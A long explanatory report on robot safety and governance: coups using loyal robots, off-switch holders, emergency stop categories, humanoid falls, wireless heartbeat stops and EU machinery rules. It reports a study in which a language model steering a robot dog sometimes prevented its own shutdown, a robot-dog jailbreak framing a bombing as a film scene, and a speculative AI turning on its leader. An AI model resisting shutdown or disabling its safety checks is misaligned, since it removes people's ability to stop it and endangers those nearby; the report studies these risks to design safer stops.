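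Robots that obey the president will also obey the next president, who may have been the leader of the opposition. Forethought points out that a leader who installs loyal AI sets a precedent for later leaders, and thinks this gives even powerful people a reason to support limits. That reason is weakest for a leader who does not intend to leave office.

In a comment on *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised another danger: anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it a great deal and cannot easily use people to control it, so an AI with its own aims could take the power for itself. Forethought accepts that such a coup might succeed only until the AI turned on its leader. This is the most speculative of the dangers, whereas stolen credentials and altered updates need only the kinds of flaws that researchers have already found in commercial robots.

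### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

If robots remove the human check on orders, their makers could try to build a similar check into the robots. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose AI agents designed to obey the law. The earlier *Law-Following AI 1* defines such an AI as one that follows a defined set of human laws as if it were a person subject to them, whether or not its user wants it to. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that governments should verify that AI agents obey the law before giving them any official power.

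The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation but questions its legal basis and whether engineers can make it work. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, according to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026). The original article mainly concerns software that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer. A robot with a gun has to apply the law within seconds to what its cameras detect, and an error may kill someone.

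A commander might order a robot to clear a public square, saying that armed attackers have seized parliament and are hiding in the crowd. The order may be lawful if this is true, but it is probably a crime if the people are peaceful protesters. A soldier might know from his phone or his family that the story is false, while the robot may have only the commander's account. Forethought warns that AI systems will by default have less context than people and be easier to fool. Researchers exploited the same weakness on a small scale when they jailbroke a robot dog by calling a bombing a film scene.

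Even a well-informed robot needs someone to decide what an unclear law means. Forethought considers three answers and finds a danger in each:

- If the robot follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writers gain power that no reader of the rules can check.
- If it follows a committee or a court, that body could command the robots to put it in charge.
- If it uses its own judgement, a clever lawyer may find a loophole that nobody tested.

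The report recommends searching for as many difficult cases as possible before the robots enter service. It also suggests a simpler rule, under which autonomous weapons would never fire on a country's own citizens and human soldiers would deal with any uprising. A robot could not always apply this rule correctly, because it cannot tell a citizen from a foreigner by sight. It could more easily follow a ban on operating inside the country's borders, because it could check its own position, but that ban would also stop it from repelling an invasion. Neither rule helps with police robots, which work among citizens. For them, compliance with a weapons ban like San Francisco's is easier to inspect than whether the software understands the law.

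Software that makes robots refuse certain orders is useful mainly against an official who has the right to command the robots but not to change them, and gives little protection against someone who controls the updates. Forethought suggests putting such rules into the contracts under which governments buy AI, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. This gives some of the power to the supplier, who then needs oversight as well.

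### Several signatures, several suppliers and outside inspectors

Forethought suggests two ways to divide command. One is to give each small group of robots its own officer, so that a general has to go through human subordinates. The other is to require several people to approve orders to a large group, possibly with a court able to veto them. Suppose an army has 1,000 robots in groups of 20, under 50 officers. A plotter who needs 200 robots has to win over ten officers, and he can choose the ten most sympathetic. In a human army he would also need to win over the soldiers under them, so dividing command restores only part of the check that human soldiers provide.

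Joint approval is too slow for a weapon that has a minute to fire. The approvers can instead agree in advance on an area, a period and a type of target, and leave the officers free to act within those limits. They also need to control the list of approvers together, because an administrator who can add names alone can get anything approved by adding his friends.

Buying robots from separate suppliers limits the damage if one product has a hidden loyalty. With three equal suppliers, one corrupt company controls a third of the robots. The other two thirds must still be able and willing to resist, which past coups suggest is not certain. Forethought notes that if all the suppliers use one company's AI to design or run their robots, that company could still corrupt every machine. Different models can also share a flaw, as four Unitree models did with Bluetooth, so an army that bought all four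 would have had the same weakness in each.

Using more suppliers also gives an intruder more update channels to try, which makes it easier to seize some of the robots but harder to seize all of them. This is usually worthwhile for preventing a coup, but less so in a place like a nuclear base, where a few hijacked robots could do terrible damage.

Inspection has to cover training as well as the finished robot, because ordinary tests can miss a hidden behaviour. Forethought wants independent auditors to have access to a model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code and records of how developers built it. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the finished model, can then show whether anyone has altered the model since the audit, but not whether it was safe when the auditors approved it. Auditors are a weak check on a head of state who appoints them and can dismiss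 them, so a legislature with members from several parties would be a better employer.

Auditors should also inspect robots that are not weapons, because police or soldiers can quickly turn them to a new purpose. Forethought argues that what a machine could do matters more than its official purpose. During a standoff in 2016, Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive that killed a gunman.

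### Who may hold the stop

Forethought also suggests giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that people control and that works even if the neural network misbehaves. In the terms used here, this is a remote disable. The report does not settle who should hold the switch, and every option has drawbacks.

If only the commander can shut the robots down, he can stop them when they are hijacked, but nobody else can stop them when he misuses them. If the maker can shut them down, a company can disarm a state, and if the maker is foreign, so can its government. A court or legislature is better placed to stop an unlawful operation, though it may learn of one too late and could be tempted to interfere in a lawful one. Requiring several offices to agree on a shutdown avoids giving any of them sole control, but reaching agreement takes time, and an enemy has more people to bribe, threaten or hack.

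A calculation shows how much the details matter. Suppose there are n holders and any k of them can stop the robots together. If each acts independently with probability p, the chance that at least k act is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. Suppose each holder has an 80% chance of being reachable in time and willing to act, and an enemy has a 2% chance of having stolen any one holder's credentials. Both numbers are invented.

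| Who can stop the robots | Stop works when needed | Enemy can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 80% | 2% |
| Any one of five | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| Any two of five | 99.3% | 0.4% |
| Any three of five | 94.2% | 0.01% |
| All five together | 32.8% | almost 0% |

With these numbers, letting any two of five holders stop the robots is more reliable and more secure than relying on a single holder. The advantage depends on the holders being independent. If the president appoints all five, none may be willing to stop the president's own robots. If one server checks all the signatures, an enemy can attack the server instead of the holders.

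The rule should also depend on what happens when the robots stop. Stopping a traffic robot by mistake does little harm because an officer can take over the junction, so any officer nearby should be able to stop it alone. In a war, a mistaken stop could leave soldiers unprotected in front of an enemy, so it makes sense to require two people to agree before stopping the whole robot force, while each operator keeps an emergency stop for the robots beside them. Citizens facing an armed robot have the most reason to want a way to stop it, but they probably won't get one, because a gunman could also use any stop button given to protesters.

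A commander who wants to misuse the robots could also block the stop signal or remove the receiver. To guard against this, the robots could run on a permission that expires after, say, 24 hours unless two of the five holders renew it. Blocking the signal would then stop the robots when the permission ran out. An enemy could also stop them by jamming the renewals for a day, so this suits police and garrison robots better than those at the front.

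Restarting the robots should require at least as many signatures as stopping them. Otherwise the commander could turn them back on, as Makris said a hijacker could do with the Yarbo mower.

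## Stopping a walking robot

Using an emergency stop on a two-legged robot can injure someone, because the robot may fall when it loses power. A humanoid is dynamically stable, which means it stays upright only by constantly moving or correcting itself, so it needs power even to stand still. The main rules for emergency stops date from a time when machines did not fall over when stopped. An arm bolted to a factory floor, for example, can lose power and stay roughly where it was.

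### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the motors' power. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, calls a stop "controlled" if the motors keep their power while the machine comes to rest, and "uncontrolled" if they lose it as soon as the stop begins.

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop |
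|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to rest, then the power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to rest | On | No |

The last column follows ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops. wenglor's *Stop Category* likewise accepts categories 0 and 1 when there is danger, and reserves category 2 for changing a machine's operating mode. A wrong command from the software can make a stopped motor move again unless its power is off.

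Both permitted stop categories work well on a fixed arm. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swerve from its programmed path. In a category 1 stop the arm stays on its path and loses power as soon as it stands still. An arm that swerves could hit somebody's hand just beside the path.

### One press of the button on a factory arm

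A worker who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague must be able to stop it with one press of a button. An earlier edition of ISO 13850 defined an emergency stop as something that a single human action sets off (ISO, 2006). According to the sensor maker Leuze, the button must be red on a yellow background so that people recognise it without thinking.

Pressing the button opens two electrical contacts inside it. Each contact is part of its own circuit, or channel, and current flows through both channels while the robot is allowed to run. The safety controller stops the motors if either channel loses current. If one contact has welded shut, the other still opens, and the controller can detect the fault because only one channel has lost current. A cut wire also interrupts the current and stops the robot.

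If each channel failed once in 1,000 presses and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million presses. The real rate would be higher, because one cause, such as water in the button's housing, can disable both contacts.

The safety controller then signals the motor drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors. RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)* describes a robot arm whose safety system has duplicate outputs for this signal. A triggered safety function causes a category 1 stop, and a detected error causes a category 0 stop. The category 0 stop is sensible for an arm, since a faulty system may not manage a controlled stop.

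Finally, the drives stop producing torque, the turning force in the joints. Engineers call this "safe torque off". The main software can keep sending commands, but the motors no longer push. Many arms also have brakes that need electricity to stay open, and these then clamp the joints.

Even a fixed arm can still cause harm after its power is cut. Mecademic's *Safety* warns that three joints of its small arm have no holding brakes, so they can sag slowly under gravity and bring a syringe needle or a soldering iron into contact with the operator.

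The robot also has to stay stopped. RobCo's arm can't move again until someone presses a reset button, and Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* adds that the reset must not create a new danger. The first edition of ISO 13850 already required the emergency stop to override every other function in every operating mode, without disabling anything meant to free a trapped person, a provision intended for machines that crush (ISO, 1996).

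The sequence ends with an unpowered machine, which is a good place to end if the machine is bolted down.

### How hard a humanoid falls

A category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may do more harm than the hazard that prompted it, according to *Beyond the Collision* in Machine Design. Nathan Bivans, who wrote the article, is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety equipment. Synapticon, which makes motor drives, also warns that a two-legged robot falls uncontrollably when its torque is cut. Both companies have products to sell, but their claims about the mechanics are easy to check.

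Take a robot that is 1.3 m tall and weighs 35 kg, as much as Unitree's G1. Treat it as a rigid, uniform rod that pivots at the floor, and suppose it is leaning by 5° when the power goes off. Gravity then speeds up the lean according to

θ″ = (3g / 2L) · sin θ

Here θ is the angle from the vertical, θ″ is its acceleration, L is the rod's length and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The fall starts slowly because sin θ is small when the robot is nearly upright, and it speeds up as the robot leans further. Solving the equation numerically gives a fall time of 1.08 seconds from 5° to the floor.

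The speed at impact follows from energy. The rod's centre drops by about half its length, and all the energy released goes into rotation. The speed of the head is then

v = √(3gL · cos θ₀) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.3 × 0.996) ≈ 6.2 m/s

where θ₀ is the starting angle. The mass cancels out, so a heavier robot of the same height falls just as fast and hits harder.

| Lean when the power goes off | Time to reach the floor | Speed of the head at the floor |
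|---|---|---|
| 1° | 1.56 s | 6.2 m/s |
| 5° | 1.08 s | 6.2 m/s |
| 10° | 0.88 s | 6.1 m/s |
| 20° | 0.67 s | 6.0 m/s |

The starting angle changes how long the fall takes but hardly affects the landing speed. The head lands at 6.2 m/s, faster than the 5 m/s kick that was already far outside the range of gentle contact. A ball dropped from the robot's full height would reach only 5 m/s. The head lands faster because the lower part of the rod barely moves, so the upper part carries a disproportionate share of the energy.

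People near a falling robot get little warning. Starting from a 5° lean, the robot takes 0.74 seconds to tip to 30°, then falls the remaining 60° in 0.34 seconds. Someone who waits until the fall is obvious has barely more time than it takes to react.

A real humanoid has joints, so it won't fall exactly like a rod. If its knees buckle, it may crumple nearly straight down in as little as about half a second, the time an object takes to drop 1.3 m, though friction in the gears would slow the fall. The rod is still a fair guide to the size of the problem, and it is most accurate when the joints are stiff.

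### Sitting down before the power goes off

The obvious remedy is a category 1 stop in which the robot sits or kneels before its power is cut. If this takes 1.5 seconds and lowers the head by 0.6 m, the head's average speed is 0.4 m/s, about a fifteenth of its speed at the end of the fall.

A humanoid needs power to stay standing, so halting on its feet is a category 2 stop, which is not acceptable in an emergency. It has to reach a position it can hold with the motors off instead.

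Meanwhile people keep moving. Someone walking briskly at 1.6 m/s covers

1.6 m/s × 1.5 s = 2.4 m

during the descent. If the robot's sensors need another 0.3 seconds to detect her, the distance grows to 2.9 m, and the kneeling robot takes up some floor as well. A robot that triggers its own stop only when a person is 2 m away will therefore still be moving when she arrives.

A fall needs about as much room as the other stop, although it is over sooner. She walks 1.7 m in the 1.08 seconds the fall takes, and a robot that topples towards her reaches another 1.3 m across the floor, so she would have to start about 3 m away to stay clear. A fall could also end with a 35 kg machine on top of her.

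A controlled descent requires the robot's legs, balance sensors and controller to work, and someone may be pressing the stop button because one of them has failed. RobCo's rule for its arm is a category 1 stop ordinarily and a category 0 stop for an error. The same rule would make a humanoid fall whenever its safety system found a fault.

A timer can limit the danger of relying on a robot to sit down before its power is cut. When someone presses the stop button, the safety controller signals the main computer to sit the robot down, then cuts the power after two seconds whatever the robot is doing. A broken or hijacked robot could keep moving until then, covering 3 m at 1.5 m/s. Shortening the timer to one second would halve this distance, but it would also interrupt every normal descent, which takes 1.5 seconds. If the robot is already hitting someone, letting it fall at once might do less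 harm, though the operator would have only a moment to decide.

Synapticon offers another approach, called "safe active damping". Automate's *POSITRON Whitepaper* repeats the company's claim that this keeps the robot upright instead of letting it fall. In mechanics, damping is a force that resists movement and grows with speed, as in a door closer. It produces no force when nothing moves, so it could slow a robot's fall but could not hold up a leaning robot. If Synapticon's system does keep a humanoid standing, it must also be actively balancing the robot, which requires power and good sensors.

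ISO 13850 exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, according to StandICT.eu's *ISO 13850:2015*, but this is a weak reason to leave the button off a humanoid. Although cutting a humanoid's power can increase the risk, a stop that seats the robot before cutting the power reduces it.

### ISO 25785-1, the draft standard

No published ISO standard specifies how a balancing robot in a factory should stop. BSI, Britain's national standards body, put a proposal for a new standard, *ISO/NP 25785-1*, out for comment. According to the proposal, the standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and the one for personal and service robots does not cover industrial sites.

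The new standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels, but not those whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home, a restaurant or a public show. According to Counterpoint, more than half of all humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment or to guiding people in public places.

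In June 2026 the draft was at stage 30.20, meaning ISO had just asked the committee's members for comments. A wider vote and final approval come later. ISO gives no publication date, but Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in mid-2028.

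Aaron Prather led a study group on humanoid standards for IEEE, an international association of engineers. *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that in September 2025 he expected finished standards in 18 to 36 months. That means between March 2027 and September 2028. The earlier date looks unlikely, since the ISO draft was still in committee in June 2026.

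How much the standard should prescribe is unresolved. Novanta says the working group wants to define safe outcomes and let makers choose the technical means. For a stop, a prescriptive rule might require the robot to be seated within 1.5 seconds, while an outcome rule might require only that the stop not injure anyone within reach. The outcome rule would let makers use better methods, but an inspector can't check compliance without agreed tests. Prather's group recommended developing such tests, including measures of stability and of how a robot behaves when it falls.

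Oitzman reports that the classification of humanoids was among the most heavily debated parts of the IEEE group's work. Agility Robotics, the American company that proposed the ISO standard, avoids the word "humanoid" in it because the company finds the term vague. It prefers "dynamically stable industrial mobile manipulators", according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

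Bivans, who also advises ISO through its American expert group, objects to all-or-nothing stops. He wants a robot to slow down, change its route or pause before it resorts to an emergency stop. He also wants the size of its safety zone to depend on its speed, the grip of the floor and the height of its centre of gravity. If a robot instead spends 30 seconds kneeling and standing up each time someone walks past, 20 passers-by an hour will take up ten minutes of every hour. A warehouse manager who saw this would want to make the sensors less sensitive.

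The objection is that such a system must interpret its surroundings correctly to choose the right response. Engineers trust a safety controller largely because it is simple enough to test thoroughly. A reasonable compromise is to let the complicated system slow the robot early, and keep a simple one that stops it at a fixed distance if the complicated one makes a mistake.

Many of the people writing these rules work for companies that will have to follow them. That is normal for standards, and few outsiders know as much about how these machines fail. But those companies also have an interest in rules that their next products already meet.

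### Agility's Digit, from falling to kneeling

Agility Robotics writes in *Built for the Real World* that the third generation of its humanoid, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop for safety. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. If Digit had trouble communicating with that controller, it fell over, a danger the engineers had not accounted for.

The company then put a safety controller inside Digit and gave the robot a category 1 stop, which also works when it loses contact. After someone presses the button, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World reports that the controller's safety functions are at performance level d, the second highest of five grades, which means less than one expected dangerous failure in a million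 hours.

Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people working around the robot, so it has kept every Digit at its customers' sites behind barriers. A reliable controller can carry out a stop, but it does not give the robot the ability to detect people.

On 15 September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it says can work near people without barriers. The robot uses cameras and other sensors to look for people and can walk around them, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees and "cowers in apparent fear" as a person comes round a corner. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* calls the movement a programmed safety response and says the robot can switch off its motors when it sits.

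If that is right, kneeling is a category 1 protective stop, and a sensible one, because it brings the robot's weight close to the floor before the power goes off.

Digit 5 needs a gentle descent more than a G1 does. It weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Modelled as a rod that starts at a 5° lean, it would take about 1.3 seconds to fall, and its head would hit the floor at 7.3 m/s. The fall would release about 1,140 joules, five times as much as a fall by the 35 kg G1.

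The corner in the video gives the robot little time to react. Someone who appears 1.5 m away and keeps walking at 1.6 m/s reaches the robot in 0.94 seconds, so a robot that needs 1.5 seconds to kneel would not have finished. A buyer should ask how long Digit 5 takes to kneel with a full load in its hands, and at what distance it detects a person who steps out from behind a shelf.

The detection relies on AI, which Agility plans to run on a computer from the chip maker Nvidia. The company says makers should measure how often such models fail and keep checking them once the robots are at work. TechAU says a separate safety controller triggers the response if somebody comes too close. This controller can only react to people the AI has detected. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report, mentions a "software-based" safety mechanism,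 which is compatible with TechAU's description because a separate controller also runs software.

These are the maker's claims about a product that does not yet have its safety certification. Agility expects to supply the first customers in the first half of 2027, before the ISO standard is likely to be ready. It is also going public this year after losing $140 million in 2025, so it has good reason to say it has solved the problem of barriers. Agility says its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours. That is good evidence that Digit can do a job, but those robots worked behind barriers, so the hours are little evidence of how safe Digit 5 is next to people.

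Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable near people than similar wheeled machines. On a flat warehouse floor, the safest design may be a pair of arms on a wide wheeled base, which stays upright when it loses power.

### ThreeHalves and its brakes

The Californian start-up Satyress has proposed ThreeHalves, a robot that would stand about 7 feet (2.1 m) tall, with a humanoid torso on four legs and a chainsaw or another tool in place of hands. A person would steer it remotely, according to Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs*.

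The company behind the Satyress robot claims on its website that the robot has fail-safe brakes and pins that lock it in place if a system fails, according to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), a Newsweek article. The brakes engage when they lose air pressure, as on heavy lorries, so a leak would stop the robot just as a command would.

Locking the joints is a good way to stop a four-legged robot, which can stand rigid if its feet are well apart. It is a bad way to stop a two-legged robot, because a humanoid that locked its joints mid-step would become almost exactly the rigid rod in the calculation above. The Ukrainian article *Стартап створив двометрового робота-кентавра* reports that Satyress chose four legs partly to make a fall less likely if the machinery that moves them fails.

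Locked joints would also keep a pinned person trapped, so rescuers need a way to release one joint without releasing the others. The brakes don't stop the chainsaw either. Satyress plans to power the tools through the robot's wrists, so a complete emergency stop would have to cut that supply as well.

Electronics For You says that operators can halt ThreeHalves by raising a palm, with the air brakes as a backup. Like a shouted "stop", the gesture is convenient but is not a true emergency stop, because software has to recognise it, so the brakes are more reliable.

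The most unusual feature is that Satyress publishes ways for other people to disable the robot. The company's drawings show weak points that someone could pierce to let out the air and stop it. The horns are also a safety feature, since they make it hard for the robot to get through an ordinary door, and Satyress says it can fit larger ones that keep it out altogether. A hijacker could not remove the weak points with software, but a vandal could pierce them as easily as a frightened neighbour could. Stabbing a pressurised machine that holds a running chainsaw would also be a last resort, and few people would get close enough to try.

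This design has not been publicly demonstrated. According to the Ukrainian article, Satyress has released only still images, diagrams and descriptions, with no video of the robot moving or using a tool. Newsbeast's *Viral το τρομακτικό ρομπότ-«κένταυρος» με αλυσοπρίονο* reports that the founder describes it as a prototype without working legs. Nobody can yet judge whether the brakes would hold. Brakes that close when something fails are an old and sound idea, and other makers could use them.

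### Wireless stops and jammers

A stop button on a thrashing robot's back is hard to reach, so the person in charge needs a handheld one. It has to use radio because a cable would get caught in the robot's legs.

The handheld unit of a wireless stop sends the robot a steady stream of short messages that mean "keep running", often called a heartbeat, and the robot stops when they cease. Pressing the button interrupts the stream. The robot also stops if the unit's battery is flat, or if a wall or another radio blocks the signal. If the unit instead sent a "stop" message when someone pressed the button, any of these problems could keep the message from arriving, and the robot would carry on.

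This makes loss of signal the same as a stop, so anyone with a radio jammer can halt the robot by drowning out the heartbeat. That is usually the better failure to have, because jamming alone doesn't let an attacker steer the robot, but the halt must be safe. The early Digit fell when it had communication problems, so an attacker could presumably have knocked it over from across the room by jamming its signal. If the robot has a category 1 stop on board, jamming can make it sit down instead.

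Designers must also decide how many missed messages count as a lost signal. Suppose the unit sends 20 messages a second, each with an independent 5% chance of being lost, and the robot walks at 1.5 m/s.

| Messages missed before the stop | Delay | Distance walked | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 s | 0.23 m | 8.6 an hour |
| 4 | 0.20 s | 0.30 m | one in 2.3 hours |
| 6 | 0.30 s | 0.45 m | one in about 940 hours |

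Waiting for three more missed messages lets the robot walk 22 cm farther but prevents nearly all false stops. Real interference comes in bursts, so the true rates of false stops would be higher, and a robot in a busy warehouse might need a longer wait. A maker who sets the limit at several seconds to avoid complaints makes the stop nearly useless.

The heartbeat also needs protection against forgery, which is worse than jamming because an intruder who imitated the heartbeat might keep the robot running after its operator had pressed the stop button. Each message needs a cryptographic signature and a number that changes every time, so that the robot can reject recordings of old messages. Makers do not always take such precautions. Unitree's radio remote, for example, is unencrypted.

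The receiver should be connected directly to the safety controller so that the stop does not share a network with ordinary commands. On the Vision 60 robot dog, the two share a network. A robot that sits down when it loses the signal should stay down after the signal returns, until somebody resets it by hand. Otherwise, a jammer could make it sit and stand repeatedly.

Bivans would go further and have the robot constantly exchange a heartbeat signal with everything around it, including other robots and devices that workers wear. This could warn people of a fall slightly before it happens. It would also give a jammer more signals to disrupt, so the robot needs a basic stop that works without radio.

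### Keeping the stop out of the AI's reach

Some robots run an AI model that can write and change programs as well as plan movements. If the stop program is on the same computer and the model has permission to edit it, the stop works only as long as the model leaves that program alone. The model could break the stop without any hostile aim, by damaging it while tidying up other code or by treating an interruption as a fault to repair.

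Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026) reports that a language model steering a robot dog sometimes prevented its own shutdown. The result shows that this can happen on a real machine if the model can interfere with the stop, but not how often it would happen with robots on sale. It also does not show that the model wanted to survive, because training that rewards finishing a task could produce the same behaviour.

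In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that experiments of this kind show some current AI systems resisting shutdown in some situations, but he argues that this is weak evidence that future systems would do so when a catastrophe was at stake. The most thorough study he discusses, by Schlatter and colleagues, used a single task and involved no robot and no significant harm. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models. Other researchers later found that clearer instructions removed the resistance in the three models they tested.

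These are good reasons not to predict a global catastrophe from a robot dog's behavior, but they are less reassuring to someone standing next to the robot. An emergency stop has to work the first time, even in bad conditions, with whichever model the maker has installed. The person using it has no time to explain to the robot why it should stop. If a robot's resistance depends on how an instruction is worded, the emergency stop should work without giving the robot an instruction.

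On a fixed arm this is easy, because the button's circuit bypasses the main computer. It is harder on a humanoid, because sitting down uses the same legs, and often the same balance software, that the AI commands. The safest design would keep a simple sitting routine in the safety controller or the motor drives, in memory that the main computer cannot change. The two-second timer should be there too, so that it cuts the power even if the routine fails.

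The sensors that trigger a protective stop must be separated in the same way. Unitree's Go2 let its language model switch off obstacle avoidance with an ordinary command. A robot like Digit 5 would lose much of its protection if its planner could switch off the program that detects people.

Before letting the robot near anyone, an owner can test whether its emergency stop depends on its main computer. Laboratories often hang a humanoid from a frame by a strap so that it cannot fall. While the robot walks in place under the frame, a technician can freeze the main computer and press the emergency stop. If the legs still have power several seconds later, the stop depended on that computer.

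## The EU Machinery Regulation and the US ban on new foreign-made robots

An owner who finds that a robot's emergency stop depends on its main computer can return the robot but cannot redesign it. Governments can set conditions that makers must meet before selling a robot. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will govern how makers design robots. The United States has barred most new foreign-made models since 28 July 2026, regardless of their design.

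### What the Machinery Regulation covers

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most powered machines with moving parts, including humanoid robots that carry boxes in warehouses.

The EU Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for the police or the armed forces. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use that EU rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover, such as a robot vacuum with Wi-Fi. It is unclear whether a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home counts as a household appliance. If it does, the regulation does not require its maker to give it an emergency stop.

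The Machinery Regulation also excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. Unitree could try to claim this exclusion for the G1 EDU, its humanoid for research and education, but the claim looks weak because the robot is a standard product that customers keep for years.

The EU regulation allows makers to show a non-compliant robot at a trade fair or demonstration if a visible sign states that it does not comply and will not be available until it does. The regulation also requires "adequate measures" to protect people during demonstrations, but does not specify a distance or a barrier. This provision is weak, given that robots have injured several children at shows and demonstrations in China.

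Dealers may keep selling machines that makers put on the EU market under the old directive before 20 January 2027. This exception applies to individual machines, not to models, so a G1 that first goes on sale in February 2027 must meet the new rules even if identical robots sold in 2025 did not have to. National authorities can order a maker to correct, withdraw or recall any dangerous machine, old or new.

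### Stops, commands and learning

Under the regulation, a machine needs at least one emergency stop unless it is hand-held or a stop would not reduce the risk. People must be able to see the control and reach it quickly, and the stop must work in every operating mode. It must end the danger as fast as possible without creating new risks. Releasing the control may allow a restart but must not cause one. The stop may trigger protective movements where necessary, so a humanoid that sits down before its motors lose power would fit these rules well.

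However, the rules on stopping do not apply to a mobile machine's "travelling function". For a humanoid, this seems to mean that the emergency stop must halt the arms, while separate rules cover the legs. Under those rules, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if its driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if a safety part fails, or if no validation signal (in effect, a heartbeat signal) arrives within a set time. These rules suit a digger, which can stop without falling over, but a humanoid may fall if its legs stop mid-step.

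The rule on power failures will also be hard for a humanoid to meet. Losing power must not create a hazardous situation, and no moving part may fall, but a standing humanoid falls when its battery fails. Where current technology can't fully achieve the regulation's aims, makers must get as close as it permits. A small backup battery that gave the robot enough power to sit down would come closer than a warning label.

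Several of the regulation's duties concern hijacking. A remote-controlled machine may respond only to signals from its intended controls, so the G1's unencrypted radio remote would very probably fail this requirement. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not make the machine dangerous. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a danger.

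The words "reasonably foreseeable" are open to dispute. Since researchers published Unitree's shared Bluetooth key in 2025, no maker can plausibly call an attack using such a key unforeseeable. A maker whose robot was hacked by a new method might still have a defence, even if someone was hurt.

The machine must record changes to its software, and the maker must enable a five-year log of safety software versions. For self-learning robots, data about the software's safety decisions must be kept for one year. Such records could help investigators distinguish a hijack from a malfunction. But the two logs are only for showing a national authority that the machine complies, and the authority must give reasons for its request. A family whose child was kicked by a robot could not use this rule to demand the records.

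The regulation also limits machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes through machine learning. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a danger, even while the machine is learning. Unitree's Go2, whose language model could switch off obstacle avoidance, would have trouble meeting this requirement. The limit on tasks is weaker for a home humanoid, because a maker could define its task as broadly as "household chores".

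A robot that moves on its own must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people, pets and obstacles, or do both if its risk assessment requires it. Agility's current Digit robots work behind barriers, but Digit 5 is supposed to detect people instead.

If such a robot needs remote supervision, the supervisor may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the robot and its working area, directly or through a camera. The robot must not be able to operate when supervision is not active.

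Limiting the supervisor's commands also protects well against hijackers. If the robot itself enforced the limit, someone who took over the supervisor's link could restart the robot at a bad moment but could not control its arms. The rule probably does not restrict the 1X employees who guide a NEO while it does laundry, because they are controlling the robot, not just supervising it.

### Outside examination and the AI Act

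Manufacturers of most machines judge for themselves whether their products meet the European Union's requirements. An independent body must examine some riskier categories, including systems that use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function, such as detecting people and triggering a protective stop.

The outside examination covers only that system. Hijackers got into Unitree's robots through Bluetooth, a radio remote, a local network and a cloud service. An examiner who tests how well a robot detects people may never look at most of these routes.

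The word "self-evolving" is also a problem, because many neural networks stop learning before the robot goes on sale. A maker could argue that such a network does not evolve and so does not need this examination, even though a fixed network that fails to detect one child in a thousand is no safer than a learning one with the same failure rate.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a humanoid, that state would have to be sitting or lying down.

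As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act treats AI in a machine as high-risk if the AI is a safety component and the machine needs an outside assessment. A self-learning program that detects people would qualify, but a language model that only plans chores might not, because planning chores is not a safety function. A user could still prompt the model to produce a harmful plan.

In 2026 the EU adopted a package of amendments known as the Omnibus, partly to reduce the overlap between the AI Act and machinery law. The package postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so the relevant stop rules for a robot sold in early 2027 are those in the Machinery Regulation.

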